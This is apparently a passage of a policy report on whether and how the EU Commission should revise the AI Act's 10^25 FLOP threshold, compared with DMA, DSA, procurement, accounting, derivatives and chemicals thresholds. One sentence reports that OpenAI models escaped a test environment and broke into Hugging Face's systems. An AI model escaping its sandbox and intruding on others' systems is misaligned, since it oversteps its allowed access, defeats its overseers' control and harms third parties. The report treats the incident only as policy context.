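Opera, which makes a competing browser, challenged the decision. It argued that people with a new Windows computer have to use Edge to download any other browser, so Edge controls access even if they never use it again. The General Court rejected the challenge on 2 September 2026 and held that the Commission had been entitled to accept Microsoft's arguments, according to *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (Stanciuc, 2026). There appears to be no public record of an appeal.

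The Edge case shows that a service can exceed a threshold without being as important as the threshold is supposed to indicate. Windows computers come with Edge, so its monthly user count can include people who open it briefly but do most of their browsing in other browsers, where businesses can still reach them.

The Commission also accepted Samsung's rebuttal for its browser without opening a market investigation. Wolters Kluwer notes that every service whose rebuttal led to a full investigation, including Microsoft's search engine Bing and Apple's iMessage, avoided designation. The hardest part for companies therefore seems to be persuading the Commission to investigate.

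An AI provider would be making an argument like Microsoft's if it presented benchmark evidence that its model is well behind the leaders. Arguing that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is outdated would be closer to ByteDance's complaint about its market value, because the provider would be criticising the measure without showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

### What the AI Act borrowed from the DMA

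The AI Act's rebuttal clause, in Article 52, closely follows Article 3(5) of the DMA. Both allow "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that a company or model "exceptionally" does not belong in the regulated class despite meeting the threshold. These arguments concern the circumstances in which the service operates under the DMA, and the model's specific characteristics under the AI Act. Annex XIII of the AI Act also uses the same figure of 10,000 business users as the DMA.

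Lawmakers copied only part of the DMA's procedure into the AI Act. Under the DMA, the Commission can reject a platform's arguments without a market investigation if they do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Article 52 of the AI Act does not include the word "manifestly" or a second stage of investigation, but the Commission's guidelines still use the "manifestly" test. A test that normally decides whether a platform gets a fuller investigation could therefore decide an AI provider's whole case.

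A provider could argue that this makes the guidelines stricter than the Act. The Commission could reply that "exceptionally" already implies a high standard, as the General Court partly reasoned in ByteDance's case. The Court of Justice's judgment in that case may influence which argument succeeds, because there is little other case law. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance judgment.

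The deadline for submitting evidence could cause more trouble for AI providers than for platforms. On the advocate general's reading of the DMA, a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification and cannot add more in court. A platform has three years of user data by then, but an AI provider often has to notify before training starts. Suppose a provider forecasts that its model will score 50% on an important benchmark, but the Commission rejects its arguments because it doubts the forecast. If the finished model then scored 48%, the provider might be unable to use that result to challenge the rejection. The courts might not apply the same rule to the AI Act.

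### The three laws compared

| | DSA | DMA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threshold measures | Average monthly users in the EU | Turnover or market value; end users and business users | Training compute |
| Who may change the number | The Commission, only to match a tenth of the population after a change of at least 5% | Only lawmakers | The Commission, "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art |
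| Where the counting method is | Nowhere at first; the Commission may set one by delegated act | An annex, which the Commission may update by delegated act | Mainly the Commission's guidelines |
| Can a company rebut the classification? | No, though it can dispute the count | Yes, with its notification; strong arguments can lead to a market investigation | Yes, with its notification; no separate investigation stage |
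| Can the Commission designate below the number? | No | Yes, after a market investigation | Yes, using Annex XIII |
| Time to comply | Four months after designation | Six months after designation | None after crossing the threshold |
| Scheduled review | Application of the threshold by November 2025; the whole law by November 2027, then every five years | Each gatekeeper at least every three years; the whole law by May 2026, then every three years | None for the threshold; the whole Act by August 2029, then every four years |

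### Why the platform thresholds age more slowly

The threshold of 45 million users equals almost the same share of the EU's population in 2026 as in 2022. A particular service can still grow very quickly. OpenAI reported about 11 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to October 2024, and about 120 million for the six months to September 2025. That growth took ChatGPT past the threshold but is no reason to change it, because the DSA is concerned with how many people a service reaches.

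Inflation reduces the real value of the DMA's turnover and market value thresholds. At 2% a year, €7.5 billion would buy about 9% less after five years, which lawmakers can correct for in an occasional review of the whole law. Training compute can grow several-fold in a year, so such a review would probably come too late for the AI Act's threshold. This is a good reason to give the Commission more power to adjust that threshold than it has over the platform thresholds.

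The DSA is still a useful example of how to explain a threshold. Anyone can check whether 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population, and no platform can influence the population figures. The AI Act doesn't specify what share of models, or what level of capability, 10^25 FLOP should represent. The Commission could name such a target when it changes the threshold, for example the 15 most capable models on the market. Outsiders could then judge whether the new number fits the target, although they would need better public data on models.

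The rules for leaving the regulated class are harder to copy for AI models, because a model's training compute never falls and so cannot drop below a fixed threshold. Under the DSA, by contrast, a service loses its designation after a full year below 45 million users, as Stripchat did in 2025. The Commission also withdrew Facebook Marketplace's DMA designation in 2025, after its business users fell below 10,000. The General Court annulled the original designation in June 2026, a result that Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) describes as largely procedural because Marketplace had already left the class.

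## What do EU thresholds with a revision timetable show?

Some EU laws require officials to review thresholds on a set schedule. For public contracts, the Commission applies a currency formula every two years. For company size classes, it reviews the thresholds against inflation at least every five years. For derivatives, a specialist agency studies firms' actual trades and drafts new thresholds, which the Commission then adopts. None of the latest revisions changed a threshold by more than 30%. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises by 30% in about two months. The AI Act could still adopt scheduled reviews and base revisions on data, but a formula would need an index that does not yet exist.

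### Public contracts follow exchange rates

Public authorities in the EU spend about €2.6 trillion a year on goods, services and building works. For contracts above a certain value, they must follow EU rules, which normally include advertising the contract across the EU. National rules apply to smaller contracts. About a quarter of the total spending comes under the EU rules, according to the European Commission's evaluation of the EU's procurement directives (2025).

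The main thresholds come from a World Trade Organization treaty, the Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members open their public contracts to each other's companies. The treaty states them in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit that the International Monetary Fund calculates from a basket of major currencies. Their value in euros therefore changes with exchange rates.

Article 6 of the procurement directive, *Revision of the thresholds and of the list of central government authorities*, therefore requires the Commission to recalculate the thresholds every two years. The Commission averages the euro's daily value in SDRs over the 24 months ending on 31 August, uses that average to convert the treaty's amounts into euros, and rounds down to the nearest thousand. The new thresholds apply from 1 January.

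The treaty's threshold for building works is 5 million SDRs. The latest conversion gave €5,404,000, which implies an average rate of about €1.081 per SDR. At that rate, the threshold of 200,000 SDRs for purchases by local authorities comes to slightly more than €216,000, and rounding down gives exactly that. The European Commission's delegated regulation *amending Directive 2014/24/EU* (2025) contains these changes:

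| Type of contract | 2024–2025 | 2026–2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building works | €5,538,000 | €5,404,000 | −2.4% |
| Goods and services for central government | €143,000 | €140,000 | −2.1% |
| Goods and services for regional and local authorities | €221,000 | €216,000 | −2.3% |

A town buying cleaning services for €218,000 could use national rules in December 2025 but had to follow the EU procedure from January 2026.

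The Commission calls the calculation of new procurement thresholds "a purely mathematical operation". It has little time, because the data period ends on 31 August and it must publish the results in early November. It therefore uses an urgency procedure, under which the act can take effect before the usual objection period has ended. The AI Act has no such procedure for its compute threshold, and one would be hard to justify because setting a new compute threshold involves a real choice, unlike the procurement revision.

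Since January 1988, EU law has provided for revisions every two years using the same kind of 24-month average, as lexnet.dk's *32004L0018* shows by tracing the wording through successive directives.

But the formula corrects only for exchange rates. In *Reaction to the EU procurement rules*, CEMR, an association of local and regional governments, complains that the thresholds have not changed in over a decade. This is true in SDRs but not in euros. As prices rise, more purchases come under the EU procedures, even though direct cross-border contracts make up only about 2% of awards. CEMR wants a large increase and automatic indexation to inflation. The 2026 revision instead lowered the thresholds in euros while prices were still rising.

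According to the European Commission's evaluation, an average procedure cost €43,200 between 2019 and 2024, up from €34,600 before the 2014 reform, although the cost fell from 1.4% to 0.9% of the contract's value. Competition also brings savings, and the evaluation cites Danish data in which each extra bid came with a price about 2.5% lower. These averages are a poor guide to contracts near the threshold. If a €216,000 contract cost as much to award as the average one, the procedure would cost a fifth of the contract's value.

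Parliament asked in September 2025 for higher thresholds and a mechanism that takes account of inflation. The European Commission replied in its *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Public procurement* (2026) that every party to the treaty would have to agree to an increase. The Commission has since proposed replacing the three procurement directives with a single law, according to Jones Day's *Commission proposes EU Public Procurement Act* (2026), but a new EU law would not release the EU from the treaty. The formula lets the Commission avoid arguing over the numbers every two years, but it also makes the choice of index very hard to reopen.

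### Company size classes follow prices

The Accounting Directive (2013/34/EU) sorts companies into micro, small, medium-sized and large. Larger companies must publish more information, and those above the small class normally need an audit. A company's class depends on its balance sheet total, net turnover and number of employees. A company moves up a class when it exceeds the limits for two of these three measures.

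The Commission must review the two money limits at least every five years to account for inflation. According to Houthoff's *CSRD*, 2023 was the first time a review led to a change. By then, inflation had reached about 24%, Hogan Lovells' *EU Commission amends the Accounting Directive* reports. The Commission raised the limits by 25%, and by slightly more for micro companies because it rounded up. Crowe (2023) lists the new limits:

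| Upper limit of the class | Balance sheet total | Net turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | €350,000 → €450,000 | €700,000 → €900,000 |
| Small | €4 million → €5 million | €8 million → €10 million |
| Medium-sized | €20 million → €25 million | €40 million → €50 million |

Before the change, a company with assets of €22 million, turnover of €45 million and 200 employees counted as large because it exceeded the limits for both assets and turnover. After the change, it counted as medium-sized.

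The Commission estimated that the number of large companies would fall by 11,614 (14%), from 82,986 to 71,372, according to Mondaq's *European Commission increases CSRD large undertaking thresholds*. The main duty these 11,614 companies escaped was sustainability reporting under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which covered all large companies. Other companies moved from medium-sized to small, and EU law does not normally require small companies to have an audit.

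In one sense, the revision only corrected the limits for inflation. A company whose turnover rose from €38 million to €45 million over the decade had not grown in real terms, but inflation had pushed it over the limit. However, lawmakers had adopted the CSRD in December 2022 using the old limits, and ten months later the Commission narrowed its scope by raising them, before most large companies had started to report. Mondaq describes the increase as part of the Commission's effort to cut reporting burdens by 25%, so the correction also served a political goal.

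Opponents in Parliament proposed a formal objection in December 2023, but Parliament did not object, according to Parltrack's *Adjustments of the size criteria for micro, small, medium-sized and large undertakings*. Lawmakers later narrowed the CSRD's scope much further through ordinary legislation.

The change was quick. The Commission released a draft in September 2023 and adopted the act on 17 October, and the act was published on 21 December. Member states then had until 24 December 2024 to change their national laws (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2023/2775*, 2023). It helped that official price statistics already existed and that the law had named inflation as the reason for adjusting the thresholds.

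Most of the delay came from waiting for a reason to act. The directive dates from 2013, and inflation eroded its monetary limits for about a decade, as prices rose by about a quarter. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by the same proportion in about seven weeks.

### Derivatives thresholds follow data on trades

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of gas. If one side of a large contract fails, the other may fail too. The EU's derivatives law, EMIR, therefore requires the biggest traders to "clear" certain contracts through a central counterparty, an institution that stands between the two sides and covers the loss if either defaults. Clearing thresholds determine which firms must do this.

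A 2024 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2024/2987, changed what counts towards these thresholds. Firms used to count nearly all the derivatives they traded outside recognised exchanges, but now they mainly count those they have not cleared. The old thresholds did not suit the new way of counting, so lawmakers told the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to draft new ones. They also indicated that the new thresholds should cover roughly the same firms as before.

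ESMA's *Final Report on the draft technical standards amending Regulation (EU) 149/2013* (2026) explains how the agency did this:

1. It took records of outstanding contracts on 12 dates between August 2024 and July 2025 from trade repositories, the databases to which firms must report their derivatives.
2. It averaged each firm's positions over the 12 dates, combining companies in the same group where the law requires it.
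3. It counted the firms above the existing thresholds and their share of the market.
4. It repeated the count under the new method at a range of possible thresholds, looking for the one with the most similar coverage.

For interest-rate derivatives, the existing threshold of €3 billion covered 813 financial firms and 108 investment funds. The 813 firms accounted for over 99% of the value of the contracts that financial firms traded. ESMA kept the €3 billion threshold as a backstop for financial firms, counting both cleared and uncleared contracts, so all these firms and funds would stay covered. The remaining question was how many others a separate threshold for uncleared contracts would add.

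| Threshold for uncleared interest-rate derivatives | Extra financial firms | Extra funds |
|---|---|---|
| €1.8 billion (ESMA's first proposal) | 70 | 15 |
| €2.1 billion | 55 | 8 |
| €2.2 billion (adopted) | 21 | 6 |
| €2.5 billion | 13 | 3 |
| €3 billion | 0 | 0 |

ESMA had proposed €1.8 billion in April 2025. Some of the 35 responses to its consultation asked it to check the overlap between the two thresholds. It found that the number of extra firms dropped sharply at €2.2 billion and that going lower would add little to the share of the market covered, so it changed its proposal accordingly.

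The commodity threshold depended more on judgement. ESMA first proposed €3 billion, but most respondents wanted €4 billion, and a few asked for €7 billion or €12 billion. The data showed that raising the threshold from €3 billion to €4 billion would release only two financial firms and one other company. ESMA agreed to €4 billion, citing inflation, new products and competition from firms outside the EU.

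That choice reduced coverage rather than keeping it the same. The number of non-financial companies above the commodity threshold fell from eight under the old method to three, although the companies above it still accounted for 39% of the value traded by non-financial companies, down from 42%. ESMA published the simulations, so anyone can see how much it conceded.

By contrast, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors dangers to the financial system, suggested that non-bank firms such as investment funds might need lower thresholds. ESMA found that non-banks accounted for 14% of the value traded by financial firms above the thresholds, and decided that treating them separately would be premature.

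The European Commission adopted ESMA's draft without changes in July 2026, in its delegated regulation *amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026). Some of the new thresholds are lower but not necessarily stricter. The one for equity derivatives, for example, fell from €1 billion to €0.7 billion, but firms now count fewer contracts towards it, and the number of financial firms above it barely changed, from 249 to 246.

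### When ESMA must look again

ESMA has to review the clearing thresholds every two years, according to Linklaters' *Revised clearing thresholds regime to apply from 10 November 2026* (2026). The new rules also require it to check, at least once a year, indicators including price movements, inflation and the share of trades that firms clear. If ESMA finds significant changes, it must start a review early.

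Some respondents wanted fixed numerical triggers, such as a minimum price movement over a given period. ESMA kept the test flexible, so it still has to judge what is "significant". Seven respondents asked that reviews never lower a threshold, because companies with long contracts could suddenly face new duties. The adopted text contains no such limit.

ESMA also warned that an early review could not deal with a sudden crisis, because changing the rules takes too long. This revision shows how long:

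| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| ESMA opens its consultation | April 2025 |
| ESMA sends its final draft to the Commission | February 2026 |
| The Commission adopts it | July 2026 |
| The new thresholds take effect | 10 November 2026 |
| Most firms first have to use them | June 2027 |

According to the European Commission, ESMA's draft was due six months after the amendment took effect in December 2024, so it was about eight months late. The process took 19 months from consultation to legal effect. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would rise about 13-fold in that time.

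The last date in the table comes from a transition rule that lets firms wait to apply the new thresholds until their normal annual calculation, which most do in June. Firms that would benefit from the new thresholds can recalculate from November 2026.

### Chemicals stay in fixed bands

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, took effect in June 2007 and has no timetable for changing its thresholds. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it, and must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes.

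Inflation doesn't affect limits set in tonnes, which is one reason the bands could stay the same for so long. Manufacturers can see years ahead which tests they will need if production grows, and officials don't have to recalculate anything. The system's monetary amounts are easier to change than the bands. In October 2025, for example, the European Commission amended the registration fees to improve the finances of the EU's chemicals agency.

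A tonnage threshold can miss dangerous substances that companies handle in small quantities. Under REACH, a company must assess the risks a registered substance poses to people and the environment, and how to control them, only if it makes or imports at least 10 tonnes a year. A company that imports nine tonnes of a carcinogen a year is therefore exempt from this assessment.

Lawmakers saw the problem and set dates to review it. REACH Online's *Article 138* gives the Commission until June 2014 to consider extending the assessment to low-volume substances that cause cancer, damage genes or harm reproduction, and until June 2019 to consider other low-volume substances. A Commission staff paper published by EU Monitor left the wider review for "a later stage". Changing the requirements could also need a new legislative proposal, as RPA's *REACH Article 138 1-10 tonnes reviews* explains.

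The law firm Keller and Heckman (2022) reported that the Commission was planning new data requirements for every tonnage band, with a proposal expected in early 2023. The Commission missed that date, and as of early December 2026, lawmakers do not appear to have changed the bands.

It is hard to say whether this stability has done more harm than good. Companies avoided spending on tests, but nobody collected the data needed to know which dangers those tests would have found.

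Tonnage, like training compute, is fairly easy to measure but indicates danger only indirectly, so both measures can miss something small and unusually harmful. REACH partly deals with this by listing especially dangerous substances one by one, whatever their tonnage, much as the Commission can designate individual AI models.

### What the AI Act could borrow

**A formula needs an index that people accept and that measures the right thing.** Official bodies publish exchange rates and consumer prices, and no single company can move them much. No equivalent index exists for training compute. The procurement formula tracks currencies accurately but leaves out inflation, which is what local authorities care about. Similarly, a compute formula that followed the largest training runs would not account for better algorithms.

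ESMA's approach looks more promising, but it depends on data from above and below the threshold. ESMA could count the firms that a lower threshold would add because firms below the existing thresholds also report their trades. The AI Office receives notifications only about models above 10^25 FLOP, so it can work out how many models would leave the upper class if the threshold rose to 3 × 10^25, but not how many would enter it if the threshold fell to 5 × 10^24.

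The AI Office could fill much of this gap under the present law. Providers of GPAI models must record training compute in their technical documentation and give it to the Office on request. The main exception is free and open-source models below 10^25 FLOP, for which the Office would have to use published figures or estimates. The Office could then publish the number of models and providers above each possible threshold without naming them. This would show outsiders how many models and providers a change would affect while keeping each company's figures confidential. The Commission would also need to state what a change is meant to achieve, as ESMA did when it ran simulations aimed at keeping coverage about the same.

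ESMA's revision also shows that a threshold may need to change when the method of counting toward it changes. For example, before the Commission ends the exemption for distillation, it should estimate how many small models would then exceed 10^25 FLOP, and raise the threshold if it doesn't want to cover them.

**A review deadline helps only if it requires a specific action.** The REACH reviews had deadlines but did not produce a prompt decision. The procurement timetable works better because the Commission has to publish the thresholds at a set time. For training compute, it would be useful to require a published conclusion with reasons, even when the conclusion is to keep the threshold unchanged. Companies would then know that 10^25 still applied because officials had reviewed the evidence, and critics could respond to the published reasons.

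The Commission could promise such a report without amending the Act. It could also adopt a list of indicators like ESMA's and commit to a full review when they change significantly. Suitable indicators would include the number of notified models, the largest known training run, and the test results of efficient models just below the threshold. This would make the meaning of "when necessary" in Article 51(3) more definite.

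## What are the risks of leaving the threshold to the regulator?

The record since 2025 suggests that a regulator may be too slow to use its power over the threshold, whereas people who object to delegation usually fear that it will use that power too freely. Governments, companies and experts have asked the Commission for almost two years to revise the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it has not changed the number and does not appear to have published its reasons for keeping it. Some of the other risks are real too, but lawmakers would face most of them if they kept the decision for themselves.

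### The requests for a revision

In a paper dated 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold and its accompanying criteria and indicators before the duties began to apply on 2 August. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, report that the paper also called for a "legislative pause". France therefore seems to have wanted the Commission to use its existing power rather than propose a new law. The deadline left little more than six months, which is less time than even a quick delegated act normally takes.

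By July, Germany was also pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September at the European AI Board, where their representatives meet, and preferred to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

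The Commission's outside experts, who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the code of practice, also wanted the threshold revised. Providers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the heavier duties, and warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. They suggested updating it, giving providers a "rapid and reliable" way to contest their classification, and exploring thresholds based on capabilities. Bertuzzi names Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired one of the drafting groups, among the experts who supported both a revision and a way to contest classification.

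The threshold was not yet too low by the experts' measure. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 12 developers with models above 10^25 FLOP, within the experts' range of 5 to 15. The experts were worried that the threshold would become too low over the next few years.

The Joint Research Centre's study recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2025, but the Digital Omnibus proposal a month later did not change the existing one. The Commission then planned a review for 2026, but Bertuzzi reported that by April it had not committed to an update.

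Little has changed in public since then. The AI Board met again on 18 November 2026. The topics Uuk lists include a review of recent technology, AI literacy, regulatory sandboxes and a talk with the scientific panel's leaders, but not the threshold. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027.

### Caution, incapacity or pressure?

An official could have had good reasons to wait before changing the threshold, because the largest known training run barely grew between February 2025 and September 2026, and more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold rather than raise it. But a regulator that has decided to wait can publish a short explanation, and the plan to hold a review in 2026 suggests that the Commission had not yet reached a conclusion.

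The argument that the regulator lacks capacity starts with staff numbers. The table combines figures from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, a parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Stan's July 2026 article, and New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

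| Date | Whole AI Office | AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | – |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 |
| July 2026 | – | 36 |
| September 2026 | – | About 40 |
| Number the code's drafters wanted | 200 for everyone implementing the Act | 100 |

The Office apparently missed its target of about 160 people by the end of 2025. In November 2025 it was also planning to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Associated Press reported an expansion of 38 people in July 2026 (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The safety unit still had about 40 people two months later, so the 38 may have gone to other units, or the figure may be another count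 of the same team.

Transformer gives several reasons for the slow hiring. Advertised salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants had to be EU citizens and wait months for a decision, and the Commission was under pressure to balance nationalities. Britain's AI Security Institute, which can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, had about 250 staff by August 2025, although it had no comparable law to enforce.

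The people and bodies best placed to advise on the threshold were also put in place late. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Commission had received dozens but still had not filled the post in May 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*), and it announced the appointment only around the start of enforcement in August 2026. The scientific panel got its members in June 2026. Applications for the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, closed in September 2025, but campaigners were still complaining the following spring about the delay in setting it up (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*).

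Recital 111 tells the AI Office to consult scientists, industry and civil society about the threshold, but the Office lacked the formal bodies to do this for most of 2025 and early 2026. The code's drafters complained that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow the frontier of AI development. That gap may have narrowed, because in November 2026 the Office briefed the Advisory Forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

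The Commission had enough staff to work on thresholds when it made them a priority, so a lack of capacity cannot fully explain the delay in revising this one. In July 2025, after a public consultation, it finished guidelines that set two other compute thresholds, and by October it had six expert studies on classification.

The regulator came under political pressure from both sides. France, Germany and industry wanted a higher threshold. The New York Times found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate more strictly. But in May 2026, members of the European Parliament called for urgent action on models such as Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had caused alarm (Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*). In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment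 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said afterwards that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted.

Those incidents are weak evidence about where the threshold should be, but they made raising it harder to defend. Lowering it would have angered the governments and companies that wanted relief, so keeping it at 10^25 avoided both disputes.

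Incapacity seems the best explanation for 2025, when the Commission lacked much of the expertise it needed. It explains less of the delay after the summer of 2026. Each cause should leave different traces:

| Main cause | What internal documents would show | What to expect in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | A completed assessment that recommends keeping 10^25 | Published reasons, and no change without new evidence |
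| Incapacity | Repeated postponements and no staff assigned to the review | A draft within months, now that the advisers are in place |
| Pressure | A draft that stalled after talks with governments, companies or the Commission's leaders | A change that follows political events instead of new data |

Journalists and researchers can ask for such documents under EU transparency law, though the Commission may withhold papers about a decision it has not yet taken.

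### Is the Commission faster than lawmakers?

The usual argument for delegation is speed, and the Digital Omnibus is a useful test of it. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. According to the Council of the European Union, Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 for a text it had already agreed with the Council. The law entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal. To make the procedures comparable, the table counts each one from the day the Commission publishes its text and excludes drafting time.

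| Procedure | Time from published text to entry into force |
|---|---|
| The original AI Act | 39 months |
| The Digital Omnibus | 8 months |
| A delegated act on the threshold, faster case | 6 months |
| A delegated act on the threshold, slower case | 11 months |

Adopting a delegated act is much faster than passing the original AI Act was, but not reliably faster than passing the Omnibus, which changed dozens of provisions at once. By December 2026, 28 months after gaining the power to change the threshold, the Commission had apparently not published a draft. The Omnibus took less than a third of that time.

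Most rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's proposal, and companies and authorities weren't ready. The Omnibus amendment took effect six days before that date. It is easier to agree on a later deadline than on which AI companies should have heavier duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly bought time, by moving the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028.

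The example therefore shows that lawmakers can act quickly when delay would cause obvious harm, but not that they would have updated the threshold. They could have changed Article 51 while amending the Act, but they left it alone, perhaps because the Commission already had the power to change the threshold. Delegation can lead lawmakers and the Commission to each wait for the other to update it.

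### A political choice without a vote

A change in the threshold can look technical but have political effects. For example, raising it to 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have freed Mistral from the heavier duties, if Epoch AI's estimates are right. Parliament would not vote to approve such a change and could only block it.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that a threshold designed to be revised defers the real decision about which risks the law should prevent. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner responsible for technology, raised a related legal concern during the dispute over the code of practice, citing case law that reserves essential rules to the legislature.

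Lawmakers themselves made the important decision to regulate the most capable models more strictly than others. They left the Commission to adjust the threshold, which is a rough way of identifying those models. A vote on the threshold would not guarantee careful debate either, as the hurried cut in the last days of the 2023 negotiations showed.

The objection is stronger where Parliament has no veto, as when the Commission raised its draft threshold for GPAI models tenfold in 2025. Parliament also has no veto when the Commission leaves a threshold unchanged, even though advances in technology then change which models have the heavier duties.

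### Uncertainty for companies

Training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros in 2024, according to an estimate the European Commission cites, so a company has good reason to find out its duties before it starts. Carey argues that a threshold designed to change offers only "procedural predictability", meaning that companies know how the number can change but not what it will be.

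Expecting the threshold to change can leave a company unprepared, even if the number stays the same. Suppose a company began planning in October 2025 to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP the following summer. Two large governments wanted a higher threshold, and a study published by the Commission's research service had just recommended 10^26. If the company had expected the threshold to rise and put off hiring evaluators, it would have started training a model above the existing threshold without being ready. A public statement that no change would take effect before 2027 would have prevented the mistake.

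But legislation isn't necessarily more predictable. Companies preparing for the high-risk rules learned only in the summer of 2026 that the August deadline would definitely move, whereas the compute threshold has stayed the same since December 2023. Fixed review dates and transition periods would probably help companies more than giving the decision back to lawmakers.

### Lobbying

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, is an example of what companies asked for. It responds to the draft guidelines of April 2025 and recommends raising the threshold to 10^26, ideally before 2 August that year, which left even less time than France had proposed.

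The same document proposes that the Commission stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, because companies cannot tell which of that data ends up in training. It also proposes letting providers use a capability test as an "optional alternative" to the compute threshold. If providers made that choice, each could pick whichever measure kept its model out of the upper class.

The submission had little success on these points. The threshold is still 10^25, providers must still count synthetic data that they keep private, and they can use test results only to contest the presumption. Judging by the public record, lobbying has not captured the Commission's decisions about the upper threshold, though it may have contributed to the delay.

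Companies also support research on the subject. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, advise the AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave the project support or input, though the authors say the views are their own. They mainly argue that distillation and small specialised models make compute a poor guide to risk. This argument doesn't particularly favour a higher threshold, and regulators could use it to justify regulating smaller models.

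Regulators and lawmakers both face lobbying. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly kept binding rules for foundation models out of the Act. A risk more specific to delegation is that few people outside the industry have a reason to comment on obscure details, such as how a company should count discarded synthetic data, even though these can determine whether its model is above the threshold.

### The AI Office's own workload

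The AI Office prepares any change to the threshold and also does the resulting work. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker pointed out that a threshold of 10^26 would greatly reduce the number of models the Office has to deal with. A safety unit of about 40 people would be tempted to raise the threshold for that reason.

There is no public evidence that staff shortages have influenced the Commission's choice of threshold, and it kept the lower number while its workload grew. An agency can also have an incentive to keep the threshold low, since regulating more companies may help it argue for a larger budget. Staff shortages are not a lawful reason to change the threshold, but officials could choose technical evidence that supports the workload they want. The risk would be smaller if someone outside the AI Office reviewed the evidence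 in public.

### Dependence on the companies' data

Companies hold much of the information needed to choose a threshold, such as how much compute they used, how they trained each model and how it performed in internal tests. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that companies make judgements about what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. The AI Office may receive the results without seeing those judgements. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without telling companies how to decide.

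Relying on developers' own test results could distort a review of the threshold. Suppose the ten largest developers reported that their tests found no serious risks in models trained with less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office might take that as support for a higher threshold, although a developer that stopped testing early would report the same result as one that tested thoroughly and found nothing.

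Lawmakers would depend on the same data as the Commission but have less power to obtain it. The Commission can already demand documents and evaluate models. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Even people who think Parliament should make the final decision therefore have reason to leave evidence collection to the Commission.

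### Which safeguards would help?

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | Does it need a change to the Act? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More precise criteria in the law | A political choice without a vote | Yes | Lawmakers must agree on a target, which may become outdated |
| A published method | Lobbying; decisions that suit the Office's workload | No | Companies can tailor what they disclose |
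| A public opinion from the scientific panel | The same two | No | The panel may have to rely on the Office's data |
| A duty to review and explain | Failure to act | Only to make it binding | It takes staff time even when nothing changes |
| Minimum notice | Uncertainty for companies | No, if each delegated act includes it | A lower threshold takes longer to protect the public |

The current criteria are vague. Article 51(3) refers to the "state of the art", which could mean the largest training runs, the most efficient ones or the best test results. Lawmakers could instead require the threshold to cover, for example, the models of the 10 most advanced developers, or every model able to give serious help with a cyberattack. Parliament would then have voted on the political question of which models to cover, and the Commission would decide how to meet that target. But the two examples could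 require very different thresholds, so lawmakers would have to settle the disagreement they left open in 2023.

An opinion from the scientific panel would be easier to arrange. Article 68 of the Act already tasks the panel with advising the AI Office on the classification of GPAI models with systemic risk. The Office could ask for an opinion on the threshold, publish it, and explain any decision to depart from it. The panel wouldn't choose the number, so this wouldn't hand policy discretion to an outside body. Its advice would be more useful if it could see the compute figures that providers submit.

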